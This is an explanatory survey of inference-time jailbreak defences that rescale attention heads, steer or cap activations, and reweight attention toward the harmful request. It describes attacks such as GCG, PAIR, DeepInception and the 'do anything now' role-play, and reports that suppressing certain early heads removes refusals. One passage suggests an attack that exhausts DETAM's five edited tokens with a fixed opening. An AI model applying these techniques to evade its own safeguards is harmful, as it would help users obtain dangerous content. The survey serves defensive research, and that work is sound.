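# Jailbreak defences that edit attention heads or activations at inference time

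## What does it mean to defend a model by editing it as it runs?

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a large language model answer a harmful request that it would refuse if asked plainly. Developers train chat models to refuse such requests, but the training leaves gaps. In *ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025), an attack that only puts the request in the past tense succeeded 42% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

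One family of defences changes the intermediate results that a model computes while it reads a prompt and writes an answer, but leaves its weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged. Such an edit can change how much one word influences how the model processes another, scale a component's output up or down, push an internal vector towards refusal, or keep that vector within limits. An operator can install, adjust or remove the edit without retraining the model. Harmless prompts pass through the same edited components, and a careless edit makes the model refuse them or answer them badly.

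In *Jailbreak Antidote*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe an attack as an algorithm that turns a harmful request S₀ into an adversarial prompt S′, to which the model returns an answer R′. The attack succeeds if a judge function J(S₀, R′) equals 1. Because the judge compares the answer with the original request, not with the disguised prompt, an answer that follows the disguised prompt but gives the attacker nothing useful should count as a failed attack. The scoring methods described below often count it as a success.

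### The attacks

A handful of attacks recur in almost every test.

- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) appends a string of tokens to the request and uses the model's own gradients to pick better ones, step by step. The result usually reads as gibberish.
- AutoDAN evolves fluent prompts with a genetic algorithm.
- PAIR gives the job to a second language model, which rewrites the prompt, reads the target's reply and tries again. TAP does the same over a branching tree of attempts.
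- DeepInception wraps the request in nested layers of fiction. ReNeLLM rewords it and buries it in a routine task such as completing code or tidying a table.
- Cipher attacks encode the request, and multilingual attacks translate it into languages that safety training covered thinly.

These attacks exploit different weaknesses. In *AdaSteer*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that the undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 67% of translated requests, 60% of GCG prompts, 30% of AutoDAN prompts and none of the enciphered ones. A defence that stops one attack may therefore do little against another, so several papers fit their defences on some attacks and test them on others. In *SafeInt*, for example, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used only GCG prompts as jailbreak examples when fitting their defence, then tested it on five other attacks.

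### One token's path through a layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a vector of numbers. That vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it. The running vector is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation.

Take the last token of a prompt as it enters some layer. The layer contains a few dozen attention heads, each of which moves information from earlier tokens to this one. A head multiplies the token's activation by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. Every earlier token has a key and a value of its own. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by √d (d is the length of these vectors), and adds a mask m, which is zero for tokens the model may use and minus infinity for tokens further on in the text. A softmax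 then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d + mᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d + mⱼ)

The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, o = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ. The layer joins the outputs of all its heads end to end and multiplies them by an output matrix. This is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and summing the results, so each head adds separately to the residual stream. A defender can therefore alter one head without changing what the other heads in that layer add. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately and adds its result to the stream.

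After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Whether an answer opens with an apology or with instructions depends on that vector, which is why many of these defences read or edit the activation of the prompt's last token.

### Four places to intervene

The earliest place to edit is the attention weights aᵢ. *DETAM* (Li, Jiang and Wei, 2025) picks out the tokens that carry the user's real request and raises their weights in selected heads. Because the weights sum to one, this lowers the total weight on the jailbreak text around the request by the same amount.

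A defence can also edit the head output o, which is computed one step later. The head still draws on the same words in the same proportions, but its contribution changes. Park and colleagues multiply each component of the output by its own learned factor, which can change the vector's direction as well as its length. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single positive factor for the whole output, o′ = αo, so only the length changes. It recomputes α from the query at every prompt token.

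Steering edits the residual stream directly. Its basic form is h′ = h + λr, where h is an activation, λ sets the strength of the edit, and r is usually the refusal direction, which is the average difference between the activations of refused and answered prompts.

The last option is to limit where activations may go. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, replace each coordinate x of an activation with

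x′ = α·tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ

where μ is the layer's mean. No coordinate can end up further than α from the mean, however extreme it was before. Near the mean, tanh is almost a straight line, so ordinary values barely move provided that α times β is close to one. Wu and colleagues also think in terms of regions, but they move activations instead of capping them: a small learned map at layer 12 shifts a jailbreak's activation towards the area that plainly harmful prompts occupy.

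An edit at any of these places affects every later layer. The methods also differ in when they act. Li and colleagues edit only while the model generates its first few tokens, on the grounds that refusals begin there. Obidov and colleagues edit only while the model reads the prompt, and the edit affects the answer through the keys and values the model has stored. Zhao and colleagues steer at every token position.

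### What "finetuning-free" covers

Papers use "finetuning-free" and "training-free" for quite different amounts of fitting.

In the methods that need the least preparation, the defender runs the model on some prompts and computes statistics. Li and colleagues compare attention patterns between failed and successful jailbreaks, and select the heads where the two differ most. Shen and colleagues store activations for benign and harmful prompts and take the direction along which they vary most. These methods can use very little data. Zhao and colleagues computed their directions for Llama-3.1 from 15 harmful prompts that the model had answered, 15 prompts it had refused and 15 benign prompts. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, they used five of each. They then fitted curves for the steering strength and tuned them on a validation set that included four known jailbreak templates, so the "training-free"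 method still involved a fair amount of adjustment.

A more complex version solves for a component in closed form. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) solves for a matrix Δ that turns any activation h into its own steering vector, Δh, which should be close to zero for benign prompts and close to the refusal direction for malicious ones. This is a least-squares problem with a penalty on large entries, so it has an exact solution that can be computed in one matrix calculation, with no training loop.

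The most demanding version trains a small component by gradient descent while the model's own weights stay frozen. SafeInt trains its map this way, as does AttentionSwitch, whose controller has on the order of ten thousand parameters for a model with billions. Obidov and colleagues report that training on 30 examples took 63 seconds on average. Although the component is small, the gradients still have to pass back through the large model, so training takes more memory than running the model does.

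Two methods fit none of these descriptions well. Gao and colleagues choose layers and settings by Bayesian optimisation, which is guided trial and error that uses no gradients through the model. To build ASGuard, Park and colleagues train their scaling factors with the weights frozen, fine-tune the weights with the factors in place, then remove the factors. The finished model is fine-tuned, and only the scaling stage, which they also test alone, is an inference-time edit.

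Even the distinction between defences that change the weights and those that leave them unchanged is less sharp than it sounds. Park and colleagues point out that a fixed scaling of a head's output can be permanently multiplied into the output matrix, with identical results. A factor that depends on the prompt, as in AttentionSwitch, cannot be merged this way. How much data and optimisation a defence took, and whether it responds to the prompt, are probably more informative than whether it counts as finetuning-free.

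Unlike editing a model as it runs, safety fine-tuning trains the weights themselves on examples of good refusals, which takes more compute and can damage unrelated abilities. Input filters flag improbable text, paraphrase the prompt or scramble a few of its characters before the model sees it, but fluent attacks often get past the filters that look for improbable text. Decoding defences change the next-token probabilities, typically by contrasting two runs or consulting a second, safer model. Editing activations usually avoids most of that overhead, but DETAM has to locate the user's real intention first, and Li and colleagues say that doing so with a separate prompt doubles inference time.

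### How researchers score a defence

| Measure | What it records | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of jailbreak attempts that get a harmful answer | Lower |
| Defence success rate (DSR), or attack rejection rate | Share of jailbreak attempts that fail | Higher |
| XSTest | Refusals on 250 safe prompts with alarming words, such as a question about shooting a goal in football | Fewer refusals |
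| OR-Bench-Hard | Refusals on harmless prompts that models tend to refuse | Fewer refusals |
| OR-Bench-Toxic | Refusals on prompts that really are harmful | More refusals |
| MMLU | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions across many subjects | Higher |
| MT-Bench | Quality of open-ended answers, as a GPT model scores them | Higher |
| AlpacaEval | Share of answers that a judge model prefers to a reference answer | Higher; 50% means parity |

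No single test is enough to judge a defence. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on a mix heavy in refusals, the success rate of past-tense attacks fell from 51% to zero, but refusals on the over-refusal test OR-Bench-Hard rose from 12.9% to 98.5%. The model's MMLU score barely changed, from 74.2 to 74.1, because models have little occasion to refuse on a multiple-choice test. Over-refusal tests can in turn miss a drop in answer quality. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a decoding defence called ROSE complied with about 90% of harmless but alarming prompts, yet its answers won only 2.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons with the undefended model's.

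The attack success rate depends on who or what judges the answers. The simplest method searches them for stock refusal phrases. Li and colleagues' list includes "Sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal", and an answer with no such phrase generally counts as a successful attack. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 10, and counted only a 10 as a jailbreak. For the undefended Llama-2-7B-chat, the average success rate was 46.0% by phrase matching and 31.8% by GPT-4o's ratings.

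Much of that gap comes from answers that neither refuse nor help. DeepInception produces many of these, since a model can continue the story without supplying the harmful content. On the undefended Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, Wu and colleagues measured a 100% success rate for DeepInception by phrase matching and 64% by a GPT judge. Phrase matching can also undercount successes, because it can treat an answer as a refusal when it warns the user that something is illegal and then explains it anyway. This may be why TAP scored 80% by phrase matching and 84% by the judge on the same model.

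Defences that edit a model's internals can also break its output, which makes them harder to evaluate. When Li and colleagues modified too many heads, the model produced meaningless tokens. The measured attack success rate rose because it was based on refusal phrases, and the nonsense contained no apology. A judge that looks for harmful content would make the opposite mistake and count the gibberish as a successful defence.

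The question put to the judge model also varies between papers. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o only whether an answer explicitly rejects the user's question, so a garbled reply to an enciphered request counts against the defence. This may partly explain Llama-3.1's score of zero on cipher attacks. Obidov and colleagues used WildGuard, an open moderation model, and found that its verdicts agreed with human annotation on 97.2% of 540 answers. Comparisons between defences within one paper are therefore much more reliable than comparisons across papers.

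### Who controls what

The usual threat model is a hosted service. In the version Obidov and colleagues describe, the defender runs the model and has full access to its activations, while the attacker can send prompts but cannot modify the deployed system. The attacker may still know the model's architecture and weights, and can use a private copy to optimise a GCG suffix before sending it. An attack optimised against the defended version, called an adaptive attack, is a separate and harder test.

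These defences do not protect an open model once someone downloads it and runs it themselves, because that person can leave the edit out. Since the edits require access to a model's internals, outside researchers can test them only on models whose weights they have, and most experiments use open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, though Shen and colleagues went up to 72 billion. Results at those sizes do not show how the same edits would behave in the largest commercial systems.

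## What changes inside a model when a jailbreak succeeds?

Researchers choose where to edit a running model by comparing its activations and attention weights on three kinds of prompt: harmless requests, plain harmful requests that it refuses, and jailbreaks that it answers. They agree that successful jailbreaks leave measurable traces, but disagree about which layers change first and how much of the difference is related to harm.

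### Do jailbreaks leave the region of refused prompts?

Gao and colleagues made the largest comparison, running 32,507 prompts through Vicuna-7B: 20,000 harmless instructions, 8,556 harmful requests and 3,951 jailbreaks from seven attack methods. Earlier studies had used about 100 prompts of each kind or fewer. At each of the model's 32 layers, Gao's team took the last token's activation, a vector of 4,096 numbers, and plotted it in two dimensions using multidimensional scaling, which keeps the distances between points as close as possible to the original distances.

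On these maps, harmful requests form a compact cluster, and Gao and colleagues call its edge the safety boundary. Most jailbreaks lie outside this boundary from the lowest layers onwards, and they are shifted furthest in the low and middle layers.

To test whether leaving the cluster really stops refusals, they took harmful requests and pushed the activation at one layer in a random direction:

a ← a + r·u

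Here u is the random direction and r is the distance. With no push, Vicuna refused more than 99% of the requests. Refusals fell as r grew, and much of the fall came within a narrow range (between 10 and 20 at the first layer). The "most vulnerable distance" is the value of r at which the defence success rate (DSR) drops fastest:

MVD = arg minᵣ d(DSR)/dr

This distance increases with depth. Gao and colleagues conclude that the boundary is tightest in the early layers, so an attack needs only a small shift there.

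The random-shift test is weaker evidence than it looks. It relies on phrase matching, so a push that only disrupts the model's output counts as an escape. In one example, the model was asked for code to exploit software vulnerabilities. It agreed at r = 30, declined again at r = 80, and began a slide presentation at r = 100. The increase with depth may also simply arise because residual-stream vectors usually get longer as layers add to them, which makes a push of fixed length relatively smaller in a late layer.

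In a second test, Gao and colleagues used the full 4,096-dimensional space instead of a two-dimensional map. They drew a ball around 80% of the harmful activations, and fewer than 40% of the jailbreak activations fell inside it. This is good evidence that jailbreaks displace activations. But the dataset has no harmless requests wrapped in the same jailbreak text, and a long role-play or a string of gibberish would probably move the activation whatever request it surrounded. The displacement therefore may not be why the attacks work. If it is, the natural remedy is to limit how far activations can move in the low and middle layers, which is the idea behind Gao and colleagues' defence.

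### Can a linear boundary separate the groups?

Gao and colleagues also report that harmful and harmless activations overlap in most layers, with no linear boundary between them. Wu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They trained a linear classifier at every layer of four models (Qwen-7B-Chat, Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B) to sort activations into jailbreak, harmful and harmless. A linear classifier computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, then picks the class with the highest score. They used 128 training prompts and 150 test prompts per class. From the 10th or 11th layer onwards, test accuracy stayed above 95% on all four models.

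The only jailbreaks in the classifiers' training data were GCG jailbreaks. On a test set that also included AutoDAN and DeepInception, accuracy exceeded 90% in most layers of three models and in the middle layers of Vicuna. Wu and colleagues therefore intervene in a middle layer and expect one learned correction to work against several attacks.

Most of the conflict comes from the two-dimensional maps, where groups can overlap even if a linear boundary separates them in the full activation space. Suppose each prompt had three coordinates, x, y and z. The x and y values range from −10 to 10 in both groups, while z is always 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. The plane z = 0 separates the groups, but a two-dimensional map designed to preserve distances will keep x and y and drop z, so the groups will overlap. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and much of their variation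 comes from topic, length and phrasing, so a small but consistent difference between harmful and harmless prompts can disappear in the same way.

*How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also provides a fairly direct check on the same model family. Zhou, Yu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the same three-way task. On Vicuna-7B, these reached 86% accuracy after the first layer, 97% after the third and 99% after the fifth. The study used a slightly newer Vicuna than Gao and colleagues did, and far fewer prompts, so its results don't settle what would happen with 30,000 prompts.

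Still, high accuracy can be misleading, because a linear boundary can fit almost any labelling of the training examples when there are fewer examples than coordinates. *RAPTOR* (2026), a study of classifiers for concepts such as sarcasm and hate speech, reports perfectly separable training data in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer. Accuracy is therefore informative only when measured on new prompts, ideally from new sources.

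Wu and colleagues tested the classifier on new prompts, but the classes came from different datasets. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a general instruction set. Every jailbreak, including the AutoDAN and DeepInception ones, started from a request in AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. The plain harmful prompts came from other collections. The classifier may have partly learned to recognise AdvBench's style, which would also help explain why it transferred so well between attacks.

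Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that classifiers can owe much of their accuracy to this kind of shortcut. They trained classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, without jailbreaks, mostly using last-layer activations. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the training datasets, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on them. Accuracy of the activation-based classifiers fell sharply on unfamiliar datasets. One for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on one set of harmful questions, detected 29% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench.

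GPT-4o then rewrote harmful prompts to make them innocuous while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The Llama classifier correctly labelled only 21% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the classifier labelled 96% correctly. This suggests that much of what the classifier had learned was how people phrase harmful test questions.

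Harder data also narrows the gap between the groups. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), a linear classifier trained on 3,600 prompts that included attacks was 76% accurate in shallow layers and up to 93% accurate in later ones. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) reports that a related internal measure separates the groups less well when the safe prompts are borderline, such as a request for an email asking a user for login details. These results probably mean that a linear boundary separates most prompts but does worst on the harmless requests already most at risk of over-refusal. A defence that uses such a boundary to decide when to act needs testing on those requests, and on datasets it wasn't fitted to.

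### Representing harm is different from refusing

Even if a classifier could perfectly separate harmful from harmless prompts using a model's activations, the model might not use that difference. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compares chat models with their base models, which have had no safety training. The AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, was 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat models and 0.907 to 0.944 for the base models. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that classifiers did about as well on base models as on chat models. Pretraining alone evidently produces most of the separation, and safety training has to connect it to a refusal.

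A jailbreak could break that connection and leave the representation of harm intact, or it could disguise the harm itself. *HARC* (2026) measures prompts along one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, and describes three attacks that work in three ways:

- DAN, a role-play prompt that tells the model it can "do anything now", lowers the refusal component but not the harmfulness component.
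- PAIR makes the harmfulness component negative, while the refusal component is active.
- CodeAttack, which presents the request as code, lowers both, and its prompts end up close to harmless ones.

For DAN and PAIR, both components rise strongly once the model is writing its answer, by which time it has usually committed to complying.

How much jailbreaks reduce the harmfulness component also depends on the model. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports the largest reduction in Vicuna-13B and a much smaller one in MPT-7B. In Qwen-14B, one role-play prompt barely reduced the component and still succeeded 97% of the time.

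If these measurements hold up, no single steering edit can suit every attack. Adding the refusal direction restores what DAN removes, but it's less clear how this helps against PAIR, which succeeds with the refusal component already active. Zhao and colleagues' AdaSteer accounts for this by measuring each prompt along both directions before setting the steering strength. The late rise is also a reason to keep monitoring or editing while the model answers, although an edit at that stage has to reverse an answer already under way.

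### Low, middle or deep layers?

Studies differ on where the decisive change happens, and together they place it at almost every depth of the model. Gao and colleagues place it in the low layers, where they first see the activations of jailbreak prompts leave the cluster formed by harmful prompts.

Zhou and colleagues locate the failure in the middle layers. Their classifiers could already pick out jailbreaks in the early layers, so they looked for a later failure by converting intermediate activations into the words the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. In chat models, words with a positive or negative tone typically appeared around layers 16 to 24, positive for harmless requests and negative for harmful ones. For jailbreaks, the tone was ambiguous. Across seven chat models, those with more uniform middle-layer words on harmful requests were also harder to jailbreak (correlation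 −0.81, though seven models is a small sample).

The case for deep layers rests on *Revisiting Jailbreaking for Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The study paired harmful questions with near-identical harmless ones, such as how to poison or pamper a dog, and extracted the most consistent differences between their activations at each layer. Gao and colleagues cite this work because the differences are larger in deep layers. But as with the random shifts, larger differences are expected where the activation vectors are longer. The experiments also strengthened or weakened these differences at every layer together, so they can't show whether the deep layers matter more.

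Some results conflict on where jailbreaks lie relative to harmful and harmless prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) maps 150 prompts of each kind on Llama-2-7B-chat. Successful jailbreaks start near harmless prompts at layer 5 and lie fully inside the harmful region by layer 15. On Gao and colleagues' maps of Vicuna, jailbreaks in the middle layers sit closer to harmless prompts and outside the boundary. The mismatch could come from the two-dimensional projections used in both studies or from differences in how much safety training the models had. Gao and colleagues' own data is not entirely consistent either. When they repeated an earlier study's analysis of layer 14 with 60 prompts per group, the jailbreaks sat between the harmful and harmless prompts, but with 500 per group they gathered on the harmful side.

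Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. An early shift carries forward through the residual stream, so it can appear at layer 2 but prevent a refusal at layer 18, where the model would otherwise have turned its recognition of harm into one. None of these measurements identifies the best layer to edit, so researchers have to find it by editing one layer at a time and counting the refusals.

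### Attention drains away from the request

The activation studies describe the result of an attack at the last token. Attention weights give some idea of how it came about.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured how much attention the harmful request receives. For each head, they added up the weights that the prompt's last token gives to the words of the request, then divided by the same sum for the request on its own:

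attention rate = (weight on the request during the attack) / (weight on the request alone)

A rate of 1 means the attack has taken no attention from the request. Over 2,000 steps of GCG on 100 AdvBench requests, the rate fell on all four models tested: Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. On Gemma-2-9B, the median across heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of the attack to about 0.3 at the end.

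Any added text takes some attention away from the rest of the prompt. But the GCG suffix was 60 tokens long throughout, so its content, not its length, must have caused the fall from 0.8 to 0.3.

AutoDAN and many-shot jailbreaking (which fills the prompt with example conversations in which the assistant complies) don't allow such a clean before-and-after comparison, so Hu and colleagues took finished jailbreaks and replaced some or all of the added text with the letter "x". As they restored more of the text, attacks succeeded more often and the attention rate fell. The drawback is that any meaningful text would probably attract more attention than a row of x's, whether or not it got past a refusal. Stronger settings of two existing defences that perturb the prompt also raised the attention rate and lowered the attack success rate, which further supports a link between the two.

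All of this evidence is correlational, but it suggests restoring attention to the request, as DETAM does. Hu and colleagues' own defence, Attention Sharpening, concentrates the attention weights without targeting particular tokens.

However, averaging over all heads may hide the ones that matter. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) compares attention maps for jailbreak and benign prompts in three chat models and describes the changes as consistent but localised.

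### A small share of heads carries much of the refusal

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scored heads by how strongly their outputs line up with the refusal direction. They studied two Llama and two Qwen models using 50 harmful requests. In Llama-2-7B-chat, some heads ranked near the top for every request, and most of the high-scoring heads were in the middle and upper layers. Without the top-scoring 5% of its heads, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave detailed answers to requests it had refused.

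Jailbreaks lowered the combined score of the top eight heads in Llama-2. Different attacks affected different heads, and one family of attacks raised the score of one important head while reducing another's to almost zero. A defence that repairs a fixed list of heads may therefore fail to stop an attack that affects other heads.

Yin, Han and Li (2026) examined what attacks do to individual heads in their ICML paper, *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*. They used only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbreak version, which left 378 pairs for Llama-2-7B-chat and 176 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct out of roughly 10,000 attack prompts. For each head up to the middle of the model, they estimated how much its output contributes to the refusal direction, then compared these contributions across harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts.

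| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Heads examined | 416 | 480 |
| Respond to harm, little changed by the attack | 80 | 43 |
| Contribution falls under attack | 21 | 20 |
| Contribution rises under attack | 17 | 19 |

More than 60% of the attention heads whose contribution falls are in the first four layers, while those whose contribution rises are mostly in layers 5 to 12. The counts depend on a cut-off for how far two distributions must differ. In Llama-3, a slightly stricter cut-off gives 7 heads whose contribution falls, and a slightly looser one gives 45.

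Suppressing the falling heads was enough to make the models answer harmful requests without any jailbreak text. When Yin and colleagues imitated the suppression on plain harmful requests, Llama-3 went from answering almost none to answering 99.5%, and Llama-2 went to 84%. The same interference with randomly chosen heads gave 4% for Llama-3 and 10% for Llama-2. They note that real attacks may also work in other ways.

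The safety signal in the middle layers persists under attack, but it is weaker. The average strength of mid-layer heads along the refusal direction was about 56% of its level for plain harmful requests in Llama-2, and 72% in Llama-3. This average ignores sign, so it also counts heads that push against refusal. Removing the rising heads cut the measured signal by only 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3, so other components must supply most of it.

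Yin and colleagues then traced each head's contribution back to individual words. The falling and rising heads behaved alike on the words of the harmful request. They differed on the jailbreak text, which pushed the falling heads down and the rising heads up by about 1.5 standard deviations each. The rising heads may therefore be responding partly to text that looks like an attack, rather than to the harm in the request. This may not matter for detection. A detector that needs no training and reads a broader set of these activations had an average F1 score of 0.888 (1 is perfect) across ten benchmarks with Llama-3, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard, a dedicated moderation model. With Llama-2, the detector scored 0.752.

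The two head studies seem to disagree about where the relevant heads are, probably because their methods differ. Huang and colleagues point to the middle and upper layers, and Yin and colleagues to the first few. Yin and colleagues did not examine heads in the upper half of the model, and they traced the refusal direction backwards to the heads that feed it. Huang and colleagues scored heads on what they write directly. Early heads may supply information that later heads turn into a refusal, in which case an attack on the early heads would weaken both groups.

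The word-level result matters most for a defender. If jailbreak text actively pushes some heads away from refusal, moving attention back to the request both strengthens the request's contribution and shrinks the attack's. Rescaling heads is less straightforward, because turning up a head that the attack has already reversed would push the model further from refusing. A scaling defence has to turn such heads down and turn up only those whose output still favours refusal.

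## How does redirecting attention between words restore a refusal?

If a jailbreak works by drawing the model's attention away from the harmful request, restoring that attention should make the model refuse, as it would if someone made the request plainly. DETAM and Attention Sharpening both rely on this idea, but only DETAM has to identify the words that make up the request.

### How DETAM chooses its heads

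Li and colleagues start from jailbreak prompts in which they know which tokens belong to the request (P) and which to the attack (T). For each head, they compute the average attention per request token, A(P), and per attack token, A(T). Averaging per token stops a long role-play from dominating through length alone. The head's score on that prompt is

S = (A(P) − A(T)) / A(P)

If a head gives request tokens 0.02 each and attack tokens 0.01 each, S is 0.5. If the two values are swapped, S is −1. S can never exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so a head that gives the request almost no attention on a few prompts can end up with a very negative average.

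Li and colleagues then average S over a set of jailbreaks that the model refused and an equally large set that it answered, and subtract:

ΔS = mean S (refused) − mean S (answered)

A head with ΔS near zero divides its attention similarly whether or not the attack works. A head with a large positive ΔS puts relatively more attention on the request when the model refuses. DETAM edits only heads whose ΔS exceeds a threshold α, set at 0.1 for Llama-2-7B-chat and 0.03 for Vicuna-13B.

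The DETAM preprint is inconsistent about which heads to select. The text gives the criterion as ΔS below −α, but the figure gives it as ΔS above α. The figure is probably right, because only its version fits the rationale: a head with ΔS below −α attends relatively more to the request when the attack succeeds. Anyone reimplementing DETAM should still try both.

Li and colleagues also compared two groups of answered jailbreaks with each other, and concluded that the original differences were not random. But those differences could still come from something other than whether the model refused. If most of the refused prompts came from GCG and most of the answered ones from ReNeLLM, for example, the chosen heads might be those that respond differently to gibberish and to code.

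### Finding the request and boosting it

DETAM first finds the request in a new prompt. It does this with a separate prompt, which contains a warning that users may conceal their true intention and an instruction to state the core goal in 20 tokens without answering. The model's reply starts from the words "The hidden intention is to". Llama-2-7B-chat needed three worked examples to do this properly. DETAM must then match the stated goal to tokens in the original prompt, a step that Li and colleagues call span parsing and don't describe further.

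In one example from the DETAM paper, a DeepInception prompt sets up a layered dream whose characters plan a social media campaign to ridicule overweight people. DETAM marks the words about the campaign but not those describing the dream.

In the selected heads, DETAM then multiplies the weight of each marked token by β = 5 and rescales all the weights so that they again sum to one. If the request had a total share p of a head's attention, its new share is

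p′ = βp / (1 + (β − 1)p)

If a head gives the request 10% of its attention, the fivefold boost turns 0.1 into 0.5. The other 0.9 is unchanged, so the total is 1.4 and the request's new share is 0.5/1.4, or about 36%. A request that starts with 2% gets only 9%, so the boost does little in a head that now gives the request almost no attention. All other tokens lose weight in the same proportion, including those of the system prompt, which in the Llama-2 tests included an instruction to be safe.

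The preprint's formula for this step can't be right as printed. It multiplies the attention mask by β, but the mask is zero for every token the model may use, so those entries stay zero. It also selects the mask's rows for the request tokens, which control what those tokens attend to, although the aim is to change how much attention they receive. Adding ln 5 (about 1.61) to the mask in the request's columns would produce exactly the effect that Li and colleagues describe, because exp(s + ln 5) = 5·exp(s). Raising β from 1 to 5 sharply cut the attack success rate in their experiments, so their software presumably did something like this.

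DETAM applies the boost only to the first five tokens of the answer. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so a reply that opens with "I cannot fulfill your request" will usually continue as a refusal. The unedited model writes everything after the fifth token, which limits how much the boost degrades answers to harmless prompts. An attack might ask for a fixed, innocent opening sentence, which would use up the five edited tokens before the model begins to refuse or comply.

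### Results on attacks

Li and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from the standard JBB-Behaviors benchmark and disguised them with five attacks: GCG, DeepInception, ReNeLLM, DSN and RS. DSN optimises a suffix to make refusals unlikely, and RS finds a suffix by random search. The researchers also used 200 prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset based on tactics from real users' jailbreak attempts.

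| Attack success rate | Undefended, phrase matching | DETAM, phrase matching | Undefended, GPT-4o | DETAM, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, five attacks | 46.0% | 1.2% | 31.8% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna-13B, five attacks | 81.8% | 4.0% | 61.6% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three attacks | 63.3% | 2.6% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three attacks | 25% | 1.7% | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, WildJailbreak | 18.5% | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
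| Vicuna-13B, WildJailbreak | 76.5% | 26.5% | 32% | 10.5% |

The reductions on the five attacks are very large, and they hold under both judges. DETAM's lead over the next-best defence, SafeDecoding, depends on the model. SafeDecoding uses a fine-tuned copy of the model during generation. On Llama-2, by phrase matching, DETAM let through 6 of 500 attempts and SafeDecoding 9, which is practically a tie. On Vicuna, DETAM let through 20 and SafeDecoding 59.

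DETAM does noticeably worse on WildJailbreak. By GPT-4o's ratings, attacks on Vicuna succeeded 10.5% of the time with DETAM and 8.5% with each of two defences that only add text to the prompt. WildJailbreak prompts don't share a fixed template, which may make the request harder to separate from its disguise.

Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) ran an even harder outside test of DETAM in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, using its default settings on OLMo 2 13B and Llama 3 70B. The five attacks, including PAIR, TAP and an improved GCG, keep revising a prompt in response to the target. Without a defence, they produced unsafe answers in 78% to 99% of cases, according to the moderation model Llama Guard. Kaneko and colleagues' own defence, which rewrites prompts and keeps learning during the attack, cut this to between 30% and 38%.

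They report DETAM only as a difference from their own method, between 0.3 and 4.1 on this measure. If those are percentage points, as seems likely, DETAM let through roughly 32% to 41%, which is less than half the undefended rate but far above 1% or 4%. The models, harmful requests and judge all differed from those in Li and colleagues' tests, so it's hard to say how much of the gap comes from the attacks.

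### Does it matter which heads get the boost?

Li and colleagues selected heads on Llama-2, then boosted the heads in the same positions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This cut the success rate of the RS attack from 96% to 4%. Boosting the same number of randomly chosen heads cut it to 22%.

The paper presents this as evidence that the selected heads transfer between models, and they clearly did better than random heads. But the random heads achieved 74 of the 92 points of improvement. Most of the benefit seems to come from boosting attention to the request, whichever heads are used, and the rest from the choice of heads.

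The transfer is odd because Meta trained Llama-3 separately, and there is no particular reason to expect its heads to do the same jobs as the heads in the same positions in Llama-2. The transfer more likely works because the selected heads are in useful layers. Boosting random heads from those layers would test this. If they did as well as the selected heads, a defender could skip the scoring and just pick layers.

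Another missing control is to boost attention to other words in the same heads. Boosting the request also reduces attention to the attack text, and an optimised suffix may stop working when almost anything disturbs it. To show that the request itself restores the refusal, the attack would have to still succeed when other words are boosted.

Two smaller experiments support the idea that attention to the request matters. In one, Li and colleagues gave the model the same jailbreaks under two system prompts, "You are a helpful assistant" and "You are a safe assistant". In the five most sensitive heads, the last token attended considerably less to the harmful request under the "helpful" prompt. The two prompts differ by one word, so prompt length can't explain the result.

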